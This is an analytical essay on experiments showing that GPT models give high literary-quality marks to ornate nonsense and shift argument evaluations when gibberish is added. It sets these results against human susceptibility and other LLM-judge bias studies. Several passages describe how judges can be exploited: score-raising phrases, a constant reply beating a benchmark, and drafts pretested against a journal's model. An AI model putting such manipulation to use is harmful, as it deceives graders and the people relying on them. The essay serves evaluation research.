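A larger study followed in March 2026. The news agency AFP described it in a report that The Star carried, and The News covered it in *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences, sparking academic concern* (2026). Heilig started with the plain passage about a man, a street, rain and a surveillance camera, then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations using several categories of words, including the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The models rated each version out of 10 for literary quality, and Heilig repeated the tests many times.

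The passage about the cryptographic hash is among the most extreme versions, and it no longer mentions the man, the street, the rain or the camera. It seems to combine all three categories, with "corpus" and "haemorrhaged" from the body, "fluorescent hum" from film noir, and "cryptographic hash" from computing. It also uses religious language, which continues in a second sentence, "Photons whispering prayers".

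The grammar leads a reader to expect an event in which one thing bleeds, another pools, and prepositions indicate where. The thing that bleeds is the "corpus" of Götterdämmerung, which is German for "twilight of the gods" and the title of a Wagner opera. It bleeds through a hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Nothing can literally bleed through a calculation, so the verb must be a metaphor, but the sentence gives no literal event for the metaphor to describe. "Eschaton" is a theological term for the end of the world, and it is hard to see how an end could pool, or how any of this could happen "beneath" a sound.

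A generous reader could still find a meaning in the nonsense sentence, perhaps that surveillance data is leaking away as the world ends. Another reader might take "corpus" to mean a collection of texts, or a corpse, and imagine a different scene. Nothing in the sentence would show which reading is right, whereas readers of the plain passage would all agree about who walked down the street.

Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the latest at the time, and told AFP that they consistently rated the nonsense higher. They did so even with their reasoning features switched on. In 2023, GPT-4 had likewise overrated pseudo-profound statements even when instructed to reason step by step.

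The Star's report does not give the marks, except to say that GPT rated the extreme phrases "highly". It also omits the number of runs, the results for each model, the exact prompts, any statistics, and whether reasoning narrowed the gap. It describes the models both as "often" fooled and as "consistently" preferring nonsense, which could be quite different rates.

### Higher than what?

The missing marks matter most for the versions in the middle of the series. The plain passage is deliberately dull, so a low mark for literary quality is reasonable. If the nonsense also beat versions that had some noir atmosphere but still made sense, the judge has a more serious fault than favouring ornate prose. Heilig moved towards nonsense in steps, so his data may well show whether it did.

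The plain passage also differs from the nonsense in sentence structure. It has three short sentences, while the extreme version has one long sentence and a fragment. *What is Good?* (2026) suggests this could affect the marks substantially. That study made six damaged versions of each of five well-known passages, by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. One version replaced sophisticated words with common ones, such as "spiteful" with "mean". Others broke up the sentences, removed the imagery, rewrote the prose in a neutral voice, or did everything at once. An LLM then rated all 35 texts, including the originals.

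Simplifying the vocabulary did the least harm. The first run showed no loss, and repeated runs showed a loss about a tenth as large as that from simplifying the sentence structure or removing the author's voice.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rare words alone earn high marks. If they did, Morrison with plainer words should have lost more. However, the two experiments changed different things. Common synonyms leave Morrison's meaning, rhythm and images in place, and the judge may have recognised such famous prose. Heilig's substitutions removed the meaning and added images and rare words together. His plain passage may also have lost marks for its three flat sentences, whatever its vocabulary. A control could join them, as in "The man walked down the street in the rain and saw a surveillance camera", to see how much of the gap remains.

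The number of different nonsense texts matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose a judge's average mark varies from one nonsense text to another with a standard deviation of 1.5, and repeated marks for the same text vary with a standard deviation of 1. With m texts and k runs of each, the overall average has this standard error:

√(1.5²/m + 1²/(mk))

Five texts with 100 runs each give a standard error of 0.67. Fifty texts with ten runs each also make 500 runs, but the standard error is only 0.22. If one phrase happens to score well, rerunning it a thousand times mostly confirms that this particular phrase scores well. Heilig rightly varied the phrases as well as repeating the tests, but the number of distinct phrases is also missing from AFP's report.

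### What "literary quality" asks for

Heilig asked for only one score, and a text does not obviously need to make sense to have "literary quality". Nonsense verse is an established genre. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers rated poems for several properties, including how much sense they made. Nonsense poems by people averaged 1.71 and modern poems by people 1.61, with no significant difference between them. Readers evidently don't expect a modern poem to make much more sense than a nonsense poem, so a judge that treated Heilig's phrases as fragments of modern verse would have some reason not to penalise them.

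The simplest remedy is to ask the judge separately whether the text makes sense. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) includes a small pilot that does this, in which ChatGPT-5 rated five haiku from 1 to 5 on seven scales. Some of the haiku got only 2 or 3 for coherence and understandability. ChatGPT-5 can therefore mark a poem down for being incoherent or hard to understand when it is given scales for these faults, although the pilot included no outright nonsense.

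Separate scales help only if people using the marks keep them separate. The haiku pilot combined its seven scales into an overall score, and one of the seven was unexpectedness, on which nonsense should score very well. A poem with 2 for coherence, 2 for understandability and 5 for everything else would average 4.1 out of 5. Judges' marks on different scales also tend to be correlated. In *SAGE* (2026), a method that has an LLM mark the emotional, cultural and existential sides of a story, the correlations between the three were 0.65 to 0.68. Some of this correlation probably reflects real quality, since good writers tend to be good at several things, but a judge impressed by the imagery might also give higher marks on other scales.

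Another limitation is that the experiment tests sentences in isolation. In practice, graders mostly mark whole stories, essays and answers, where the surrounding text can give a strange sentence meaning. A whole page of such sentences might be easier to recognise as nonsense, but it might not be, since e-rater gave BABEL's longest essays its highest marks. Testing single sentences keeps the experiment cheap and controlled, but it doesn't show whether one nonsensical sentence would change the mark of an otherwise sensible story.

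AFP's report mentions no human ratings of the same phrases, so the study as reported shows that GPT rates nonsense higher than a flat description, but not whether people would too. Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the study, doubts that people are so different.

### Nonsense added to an argument

Heilig's other test avoids most of these difficulties. He added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate the argument. Taste matters much less here, because a meaningless phrase adds no evidence and doesn't change whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The test also doesn't need a panel of readers to establish that the argument is as strong as before.

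According to The Star, the nonsense influenced GPT's responses, sometimes in the argument's favour and sometimes against it. A lower rating is fairly easy to defend, because people who break into gibberish halfway through a case lose credibility, and a grader might reasonably mark the text down for clarity. There is no such defence for a higher rating, which resembles the effect of the four-word phrases of 2024. Those phrases were found by searching for words that raised a judge's scores, while Heilig's nonsense was designed to sound literary.

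An effect that raises some marks and lowers others is harder to measure than one that always raises them. If half the arguments gain a point and half lose one, the average change is zero, even though every mark has changed. Averaging the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction, avoids this cancellation but also counts random variation in the judge's marks. If repeated marks for the same argument follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, any two of them differ by 2/√π, or about 1.13, on average. Marking each argument once with nonsense and once without could therefore show an average change of 1.13 points even if the nonsense had no effect. Averaging 25 marks for each version would reduce this false effect to about 0.23.

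So the result is hard to interpret without a baseline for how much GPT's evaluations vary when the argument stays the same. AFP's report doesn't give one, nor does it describe the arguments or how often each direction occurred. If the shifts do exceed the baseline, it would be useful to know whether a given phrase pushes every argument the same way, because a dishonest writer could use a phrase that reliably helps. A phrase with unpredictable effects makes the grader unreliable without giving the writer an advantage.

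Based on this research, Heilig expects that as developers build more independent agents and bring aesthetics into them, more agents will "seem irrational to us human beings". The argument test is much stronger evidence for this than the marks for literary quality. An agent's bad taste in prose poems affects only people who want prose poems, but an agent could do real damage if a mention of the eschaton changed its assessment of a business proposal. However, the experiment only had GPT evaluate arguments, not act on them.

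### The "literary experiment"

After publishing the August test, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that somebody at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognise the phrases. That is possible. The post criticised OpenAI's newest model, which would have given the company a motive, and it is suggestive that GPT applied the label to particular phrases.

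But the same observation could come about in several other ways:

- Heilig had put the phrases on the public web, so a later model could have met them in its training data, along with his description of them, without anybody at OpenAI intending it.
- A chatbot with web search could have found the post while replying.
- "Literary experiment" is a fairly natural description of such text. If GPT used it in 5% of its replies anyway, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 replies would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

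Testing new phrases would help to separate these explanations, much as Herrera-Berg and colleagues used new statements in 2023 to check for recall. If GPT applied the label equally often to the new phrases, it would be describing a type of text rather than recognising a particular one. If it applied the label only to the published phrases, that would suggest recognition, which could still be due to either a deliberate change or ordinary training data.

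Testing a model whose weights had not changed since before the post, with web search turned off, would help tell those two explanations apart. Such a model can't have picked up the phrases from later training, so if its replies to them changed, somebody presumably altered the instructions or filters around it. A statement from OpenAI would be the best evidence, but AFP's report includes none.

Whatever the cause, recognition would make the March results harder to interpret. A model that recognises a phrase from a test of AI judges might score it lower than new nonsense of the same kind, in which case results from the published phrases would understate the weakness in the newer models. If OpenAI made a change, it evidently didn't remove the general preference, because Heilig still found it in GPT-5.4.

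### Other companies' models

OpenAI released the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 over about seven months. They are better evidence that the effect lasts than that it is widespread, since successive models from one company probably share much of their data and training. Heilig suggests that such effects can pass from one version to the next because companies increasingly use AI models to judge each other's work during development. The persistence he found is consistent with this, but it could also occur if the company kept training new models on similar text with similar methods.

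Other companies' judges may have the same weakness. Readers who discussed the August post online understood it to mean that Anthropic's Claude also classed GPT-5's prose as literature. Models from several developers had already overrated pseudo-profound statements in 2023.

*SAGE* compared judges more recently, but on ordinary stories. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet marked the same 30 stories, and their marks had an overall correlation of 0.78, with Claude's about half a point lower. Judges that agree this closely may also make some of the same mistakes. But one judge's marks account for only about 60% of the variation in the other's, and agreement on real stories doesn't guarantee agreement on nonsense. For instance, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o both agreed well with people on real answers to questions, yet Llama accepted empty answers far more often.

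Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Heilig's test on another company's models or on OpenAI models released since GPT-5.4. A repeat would be inexpensive, since the plain passage and three of the word categories are public and each trial needs only a few dozen words and a score. The best version would use new phrases, include an intelligible passage in the same ornate style, and ask for a score for sense as well as one for literary quality.

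## Whether human readers are fooled by the same text

Henry Shevlin, the Cambridge researcher, agreed with Heilig that nonsense can short-circuit an AI's judgement. But he told AFP, in an interview carried by The Star, that it was "just not clear" to him that people are very different. He reasoned that almost every form of intelligence has blind spots and biases, so language models should have some too.

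It is unclear whether people would also rate the cryptographic-hash passage above the plain one. Without human ratings of Heilig's phrases, the evidence has to come from how people respond to other kinds of nonsense and to AI-written fiction.

Shevlin also warned that the effect could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of academic journals that use LLMs to review submissions. This risk would remain even if people shared the weakness. An author who knows which model a journal uses can try out 50 drafts on it before submitting, but can't do this with human reviewers, who would also differ in which jargon impresses them.

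### Who finds nonsense profound

In 2015 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues published four studies of what they called "pseudo-profound bullshit". The statements that GPT-4 and other models overrated in 2023 came from these studies. The researchers had taken them from websites that arrange random buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". One site drew its words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, who writes about spirituality and alternative medicine. The sentences have no intended meaning, so readers supply any meaning they find.

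In the first study, about 280 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated ten of these statements for profundity. The average rating was 2.6 out of 5, and about a quarter of the students averaged 3 or more. In a later study, people rated Chopra's real tweets only slightly higher than the random sentences.

The most receptive people tended to do worse on tests of verbal ability and on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They were also more likely to believe in the paranormal. The correlations were moderate, so many people did not fit the pattern.

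Some people might call everything profound, so Pennycook and colleagues also asked participants to rate motivational sayings, such as "Wet people do not fear the rain", and mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". Ratings of the nonsense were more clearly linked to thinking style and supernatural belief than ratings of the other statements were. The researchers concluded that people who resist this kind of nonsense notice when an impressive sentence is too vague to mean anything, and are not just sceptical of everything.

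The best evidence for Shevlin's view is that people ranked the three types of statement in the same order as GPT-4 later did, with nonsense above clear, dull sentences. But they also ranked impressive sentences that made sense above the nonsense.

Heilig's nonsense may be harder for readers to find meaning in. "Wholeness" and "infinite" belong to the same vague vocabulary, so readers can easily imagine what a sentence containing both might mean, but they would need much more effort to work out how an eschaton could pool beneath a hum. People were also asked a different question, how profound the statements were. The lowest rating, "not at all profound", was right for both platitudes and gibberish, so the ratings don't show how many people noticed that the statements were meaningless.

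### Ern Malley

Pennycook's participants were not literary experts. The best-known evidence about experts is an Australian hoax from 1943, when two poets, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, invented a dead mechanic and insurance salesman called Ern Malley and wrote his complete works. By their own account, this took them an afternoon and evening. They disliked modernist poetry and wanted to see whether its admirers could tell it from nonsense. They took words and phrases from books on their desks, including a dictionary, a volume of Shakespeare and an American report on draining mosquito swamps, and said they had a rule against any coherent theme.

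Max Harris, the young editor of the modernist magazine *Angry Penguins*, received the poems with a letter from Malley's sister, who was also fictitious. He thought a major poet had written them and devoted much of an issue to them in 1944. A Sydney newspaper exposed the hoax soon afterwards.

The Ern Malley affair shows that an expert reader can admire text whose authors say they put no meaning into it. Harris knew modern poetry far better than most people, which may have made him easier to fool, because he was used to poems that do not make sense at first reading. Someone who never read modern poetry might have rejected Malley's poems at once, but for the bad reason that they were hard to understand.

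But the hoax involved one main reader, no comparison poems and a moving story about a neglected genius who had died at 25, so it can't show how often experts make this mistake or whether Harris would have liked the poems without the story. The poems may also not have been nonsense. Both authors were skilled poets, they had a motive to exaggerate their haste, and the opening poem was a reworked version of something McAuley had written seriously. The English critic Herbert Read defended the poems after the hoax was exposed, and later poets have admired them while knowing how they were written. These readers thought that two poets trying to write rubbish had written something good by accident, and any test of literary nonsense has to allow for that possibility.

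### Readers who prefer ChatGPT's stories

In a recent study of AI fiction, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one short story, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. People wrote three of the six stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports. Ratings were also higher when readers believed a person had written the story, whether or not this was true.

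In two further experiments, another 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. In one experiment, only four in ten guessed correctly, and headlines focused on this result, as in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). In the other, 52% guessed correctly, about the rate expected by chance.

The lower figure, 39% according to Il Foglio, is below the 50% expected from guessing. If about half of the 905 people took part in that experiment, the gap is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. These readers could apparently tell the stories apart but mistook ChatGPT's for the human one. *Bot or not*, an earlier version of the study, found that readers with experience of AI guessed better, but found no such link for expertise in fiction.

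With so many readers, the averages for these six stories are precise, but three stories by people and three by ChatGPT are a small sample, and different stories might have reversed the result.

Readers who prefer AI prose may still dislike nonsense, and nothing in the reports suggests that ChatGPT's stories were incoherent. Il Foglio says that AI texts are often easier to understand than human ones, and quotes the psychologist Cameron Jones, who was not involved in the study, describing the models as "average, inoffensive and accommodating". If readers liked the stories because they were easy to follow, they should dislike the cryptographic-hash passage. The study therefore supports Shevlin only in a general way, by showing that ordinary readers and LLM judges can share a taste that many critics do not.

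### Experts against everyone else

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), asked people and LLMs to judge the same stories. They had 60 people and 60 LLMs write stories of up to five sentences, each including three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After they removed stories that were far too long or short, 431 remained.

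Two graduate psychology students with experience of creative writing, who served as the experts, rated all the stories, as did Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. Another 96 people without such experience rated 273 of them, with five ratings per story. Here are the average ratings for creativity, out of 5:

| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
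| LLMs | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The non-experts and the LLMs gave the human stories almost the same average score. Both groups preferred the AI stories, and the LLMs did so by a wider margin. The experts preferred the human stories.

Ismayilzada and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from automated measures. Experts' ratings rose most clearly with "semantic diversity", which is how much a story's meaning differs from other stories written from the same three words. Ratings from non-experts and LLMs fell with semantic diversity and rose with the number of different words in the story. The researchers suggest that complex language makes stories seem more creative than they are to untrained readers. If so, non-experts and LLMs might both overrate pseudo-literary nonsense, which is full of unusual words.

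However, the equation that predicts the ratings doesn't include whether a human or an AI wrote the story. AI stories had more distinct words and less semantic diversity than human ones, so any preference for AI stories would look like a preference for those two features, even if raters preferred them for another reason. A better test would check whether ratings also rise with the number of distinct words among the AI stories alone.

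The two experts did not know who had written each story, but when asked to guess they were right 94% of the time, so they may have marked the AI stories down for being AI fiction. The non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still gave the AI stories higher ratings, so most of them were not mistaking AI stories for human ones.

Non-experts also explained how they recognised AI stories. Some called them "gibberish", "nonsense" or "hard to read", and one complaint was about "lots of pointless adjectives". So although the group rated AI stories as more creative, at least some of its members thought they made less sense. The paper groups these comments by theme and does not link them to individual ratings, so they may have come from the minority who preferred human stories. But one person could also find a story both creative and nonsensical, and a single creativity score would not record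 the second opinion.

Separate scores may not solve this for LLMs. The judges also rated originality, surprise and effectiveness, and the correlations between the four ratings were 0.64 to 0.74 for non-experts, 0.83 to 0.89 for experts and 0.92 to 0.99 for the LLMs. The LLMs were in effect giving nearly the same score four times. But none of the four scales measured whether the story made sense, and a judge might rate that independently of the others.

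### Surface-focused and holistic readers

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that experts and other readers want different things from a story, and that this explains why studies of AI fiction disagree. They combined five existing collections, totalling 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in mood. Their method is based on the idea that each reader judges a story by a weighted sum of its features, as e-rater did for essays, but with personal weights. But they found that a random forest, which combines many decision trees and allows features to interact, predicted readers' choices better than a simple sum. They trained one forest per reader on pairs of stories, recorded how much each feature contributed to its predictions, and sorted the readers into two groups by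 these contributions.

The first group, labelled surface-focused, consisted mainly of non-experts, who cared most about sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The second group, the holistic readers, were mostly critics and professional writers, who cared most about the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences, rhetorical variety and how feeling changes through the story. The groups matched expertise well even though the method had no information about who was an expert.

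It is tempting to conclude that surface-focused readers would fall for nonsense and holistic readers would not. The evidence doesn't go that far, because the readers had judged different stories:

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | How often readers preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 12 LLMs | 23.0% |
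| Critics | Patricio Pron, a Spanish-language novelist | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Critics and writers | New Yorker authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Readers further down the table are more expert, but the human writers are also better. Business students might well have preferred the New Yorker stories too. The division of readers into two groups could also partly reflect the collections they read, since a feature can only influence readers' choices if it varies among the stories they have seen.

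The features can't identify nonsense either. One of them, local coherence, measures how similar in meaning neighbouring sentences are. The human stories that experts favoured scored lower on it than the AI stories, and Marco and colleagues suggest that experts appreciate less predictable transitions. A sequence of unrelated sentences would also score low, so the measure can't distinguish an unpredictable transition from a meaningless one. Experts presumably can, but none of the five collections was designed to test this.

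### A jumbled answer with the higher mark

If people often gave nonsense high marks, AI judges trained on those marks would learn to do the same. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces what seems to be an example of this from a training dataset for AI judges. The question asks whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhea. One answer is "no", and the other is a long list of unrelated questions about barking dogs, sunburn and pillowcases. On a scale of 1 to 10, the labels are 2 for "no" and 4 for the list.

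Feng and colleagues describe such labels as human biases and use them to argue that human judgement is a poor standard for testing AI judges. But the example comes from JudgeLM-100K, and Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), who made this dataset, explain in *JudgeLM* that GPT-4 gave the scores. They checked and relabelled only a separate validation set of 5,000 examples. The 2 and the 4 are therefore another case of an LLM judge preferring a jumble to a correct answer.

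The egg example is also milder than it first appears. Near its end, the jumbled answer repeats the question and says that no, eggs are a good source of protein and generally safe in moderation. Feng and colleagues write that the text doesn't address the question in any meaningful way, but GPT-4 may have given it credit for this passage, which says more than the bare "no". It also scored only 4 out of 10. A second example is harder to excuse. GPT-4 gave a 10 both to an answer that is a good article title and to one that follows a good title with an unrelated poem and part of an essay.

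Feng and colleagues blame a bias towards long answers, but in their third example a short, cautious answer scores 10 and a longer, descriptive one scores 7. Zhu and colleagues print a sample from their data in which the correct answer, the single digit "4", gets a 10 and an unfinished sentence gets a 1. These cases are all hand-picked, so they don't show how many of the 100,000 training examples have bad labels.

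Another part of Feng's study gives better evidence that people are unreliable. Twenty graduate students compared pairs of answers to 50 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of different strengths, and on 33.2% when all the answers came from one model. On the full set of 650 questions, GPT-5-Chat's verdicts conflicted on 14.3% and 43.6% of pairs, respectively, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 7.2% and 25.0%.

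People therefore look about as inconsistent as a good LLM judge, but the comparison is slightly unfair to them. Feng and colleagues showed each pair of answers to one person in one order and to another person in the reverse order, so that nobody could rely on memory. The human figures include differences of opinion between people, whereas each model only had to agree with itself. Inconsistent readers also don't necessarily overrate nonsense. They may disagree about two good answers but all reject a list of questions about pillowcases.

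### What a direct comparison needs

None of the existing studies had experts, non-experts and LLMs all rate deliberate literary nonsense. Pennycook's participants and GPT-4 rated the same nonsense, but the text was not literary and no experts took part. Ismayilzada and colleagues used ratings from experts, non-experts and LLMs, but included no deliberate nonsense.

A study of literary style comes closer to the right design. Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals wrote or collected passages in various styles, inspired by Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial incident in 99 ways. They then asked 556 people and a panel of LLMs which of two texts better captured a given style (Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, 2025). Both groups saw the same texts and answered the same question, so any difference in the answers was a difference between people and models.

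The same method would work for Heilig's passages. If people and models both give marks out of 10, the difference between the marks for the two passages is more informative than the marks alone. Suppose a model gives the nonsense an 8 and the plain passage a 5, while readers give them a 5 and a 2. The model's marks are higher, but both rate the nonsense 3 points above the plain passage, and Shevlin is right. If readers instead give the nonsense a 3 and the plain passage a 4, they rate the nonsense 1 point below the plain passage, a 4-point difference from the model, and Shevlin is wrong about this case.

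The wording of the question matters as much as the texts. People asked only to rate "literary quality" may assume that someone has already checked that the passage makes sense, as Harris assumed with Ern Malley's poems. A study should also ask readers and models to say in a sentence what happens in each passage. A reader or model that confidently describes events that aren't in the passage has been fooled, but a reader who rates the nonsense an 8 and admits to having no idea what it describes has unusual taste.

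A study needs both lay and expert readers because it is hard to guess which group would be fooled more easily. Lay readers have agreed with LLMs about AI fiction and experts have disagreed, which suggests that lay readers are easier to fool. But lay readers may have little patience for obscure prose, and experts are used to giving difficult writing the benefit of the doubt. Comparing the groups would take more experts than these studies have had. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other would choose the nonsense, and each person compares one pair, a study needs about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if each person compared several pairs, but two experts are too few to show much about experts in general.

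## Why a model might prefer nonsense

Nobody has established why GPT models rate Heilig's nonsense higher than a plain description. The models may be scoring surface cues, or treating nonsense as experimental writing. They may be basing their scores for every criterion on one overall impression. They may have picked up this preference from other models, or they may score any text unlike their training data erratically. Several of these explanations could be true. Researchers have tested parts of each, but nearly always on texts that make sense.

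Four passages help to show where the explanations disagree. Heilig used the plain description and the ornate nonsense, and the other two are new examples:

| | Makes sense | Makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." | "The rain parked the Thursday. It was folding. He saw a surveillance spoon." |
| Ornate | "Rain needled the gutters as he passed, and above the pharmacy a surveillance camera turned to follow him." | "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." |

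### Surface cues

A model that has learned to associate rare words and striking images with admired prose can give higher marks to text that contains them, even if the sentences mean nothing. E-rater rewarded BABEL's vocabulary in much the same way. If this is the cause, the ornate nonsense should score about as well as the ornate description, and the plain nonsense should score badly.

Some results on ordinary stories are consistent with this. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that LLM judges gave higher creativity ratings to stories with a larger number of different words. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared one LLM judge with human readers on 200 short stories. Readers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings for novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's creativity ratings correlated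 most strongly with its ratings for elaboration (the amount of detail), but not with surprise.

The damaged literary passages in *What is Good?* complicate this. DeepSeek's R1 marked the five famous passages and their damaged versions out of 10, in five separate runs. Here are the average losses:

| What the researcher changed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Replaced sophisticated words with common ones | 0.41 |
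| Removed imagery | 0.56 |
| Made the rhythm uniform | 1.99 |
| Replaced the author's voice with neutral prose | 2.34 |
| Simplified the sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these | 5.64 |

Heilig's nonsense is full of rare words and images, but removing these two features lowered scores the least. The drops were almost the same in a single run with a second model, Qwen's QwQ. Difficulty alone did not raise scores either. News reports had the highest reading level in the study's wider collection, at about the American twelfth grade, but R1 gave them only about 6 out of 10. It gave the literary passages, which were at about a seventh-grade level, between 8 and 10.

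This counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which longer words earn higher marks. But Heilig added cues to a plain text, whereas this study removed them from famous ones. R1 named the author or book in its reasoning for four of the five passages in the study's literary tier, so it may have rated them partly or wholly on reputation.

Sentence structure and voice are surface cues too, because a text can have them without meaning anything. The ornate nonsense has a main clause followed by a trailing participle, a common structure in literary prose. The version of Morrison with every kind of damage begins "The house was bad. It had bad feelings." It makes sense and reads much like Heilig's plain passage, but it scored more than six points below the original. R1 evidently gives little credit for sense alone. Literary style doesn't guarantee a high score either. An imitation of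 Morrison about a barn that remembers screams averaged 9.0, but an imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro got only 5.8.

In the study, R1's reasoning often praised precise vocabulary in the best passages, but simplifying the vocabulary barely changed the marks. A judge could likewise credit the word choice in a nonsense passage when something else caused the mark, which is a reason not to rely on GPT's own account of what it liked. However, the study included no incoherent texts and no human marks for comparison, and neither of its judges was a GPT model.

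A better test would rewrite the ornate nonsense in two steps. The first step would keep the grammar but replace the ornate words with common ones: "The god's body bled through secret code, an ending pooling in empty space beneath a hum." The second would also split the sentence into short ones: "The body bled through code. The ending pooled. It was under a hum." If the score drops after the first step, the judge was rewarding vocabulary. If it drops only after the second, the judge was rewarding sentence structure. If it stays high after both, neither explains the score.

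### Charitable reading

Asking a judge to rate a text's literary quality implies that the text is literature. The judge may then treat its lack of sense as deliberate, as Max Harris did with Ern Malley's poems. GPT's description of Heilig's phrases as a "literary experiment" fits this explanation, though the model may have used those words for another reason. If the explanation is right, nonsense should get lower marks when the instructions no longer imply that the text is literature. The explanation is also consistent with a decent mark for the plain nonsense, which could pass for surrealism.

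There is some evidence that judges accept such premises. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM judges reinforced assumptions built into a question, particularly when interpreting humour. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2026) reports that small changes to the prompt made LLM judges' verdicts on creativity inconsistent.

The best evidence that framing changes a literary verdict comes from Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, the full account of the Princeton style experiment. They took 30 of Queneau's *Exercises in Style* in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the named style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels that presented GPT-4's text as human and Queneau's as AI-generated. This is how often each group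 chose GPT-4's version:

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. All 13 models shifted more than people did. The effect remained when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame was not the main cause.

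The authorship labels changed even judgements that look factual. One exercise forbids the letter e, but GPT-4's attempt uses it nine times. Models chose this attempt in 11 of 38 runs when the label was correct and in 23 of 36 when the label said a human had written it. One model's explanation was that the attempt "successfully captures the essence" of the style. People chose it less often under the human label.

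In the Cockney exercise, the human version spells out the accent so heavily that a reader almost has to say it aloud. Models praised its commitment to the dialect when the labels were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped. So a judge can count difficulty as a merit or a fault depending on what it has been told about the author, which is very close to what the charitable explanation requires.

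However, Haverals and Martin left out the exercises that fundamentally disrupt comprehension, which are the ones most like Heilig's nonsense. Their analysis of the models' written reasons also suggests a limit to charity. They compared what the same model wrote about the same two texts under correct and swapped labels. Arguments about following the style's rules switched to the other text in 30.1% of cases, but arguments about clarity did so in only 9.0%. A judge's view of which text is clearer seems to change less with the labels than most of its other views do.

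Heilig also added nonsense to arguments, which sometimes raised GPT's evaluation of them. Charity towards literature can't explain that result, because a request to evaluate an argument doesn't imply that a stray phrase about photons is art. Such charity could still explain the marks for literary quality.

A researcher could test the explanation by telling the judge that a passage comes from a prize-winning experimental novel, or from a program that strings words together at random. All four passages need both labels, because an unflattering label probably lowers every score. Suppose the random-program label lowers the plain description's score from 5 to 4 and the ornate nonsense's score from 8 to 3. The nonsense loses four points more than the description, and that difference measures how much a charitable reading had raised the nonsense's score.

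### Merged criteria

An AI judge might form a single impression of a text and base every score on it, whereas people can admire a poem's sound and still say that it makes no sense. If the imagery impressed such a judge, it would also rate the text highly for coherence, so a separate coherence score would not expose the nonsense. Another explanation is still needed for why the judge would find nonsense attractive in the first place.

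Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for merging in Arena-Hard-Auto, the chatbot benchmark that a constant reply had beaten in 2024. Four LLM judges scored answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict. The researchers then measured how closely the criteria agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the same items by two criteria and takes the difference d between each item's two ranks. If there are no ties among n items, the correlation is

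ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If a second ranking of ten items swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on, every item moves one place, so the sum of d² is 10 and ρ is 1 − 60/990, or about 0.94. In the study, the correlations averaged over the four judges were above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. The criteria therefore put the items in nearly the same order, despite their quite different names.

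Real quality is unlikely to explain correlations this high. A better chatbot may well do better on several criteria, but more complete answers are usually less concise, and safety has little to do with style.

Feuer and colleagues also asked how far the five scores explain the overall verdict. They fitted the equation

verdict = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + b₃f₃ + b₄f₄ + b₅f₅ + error

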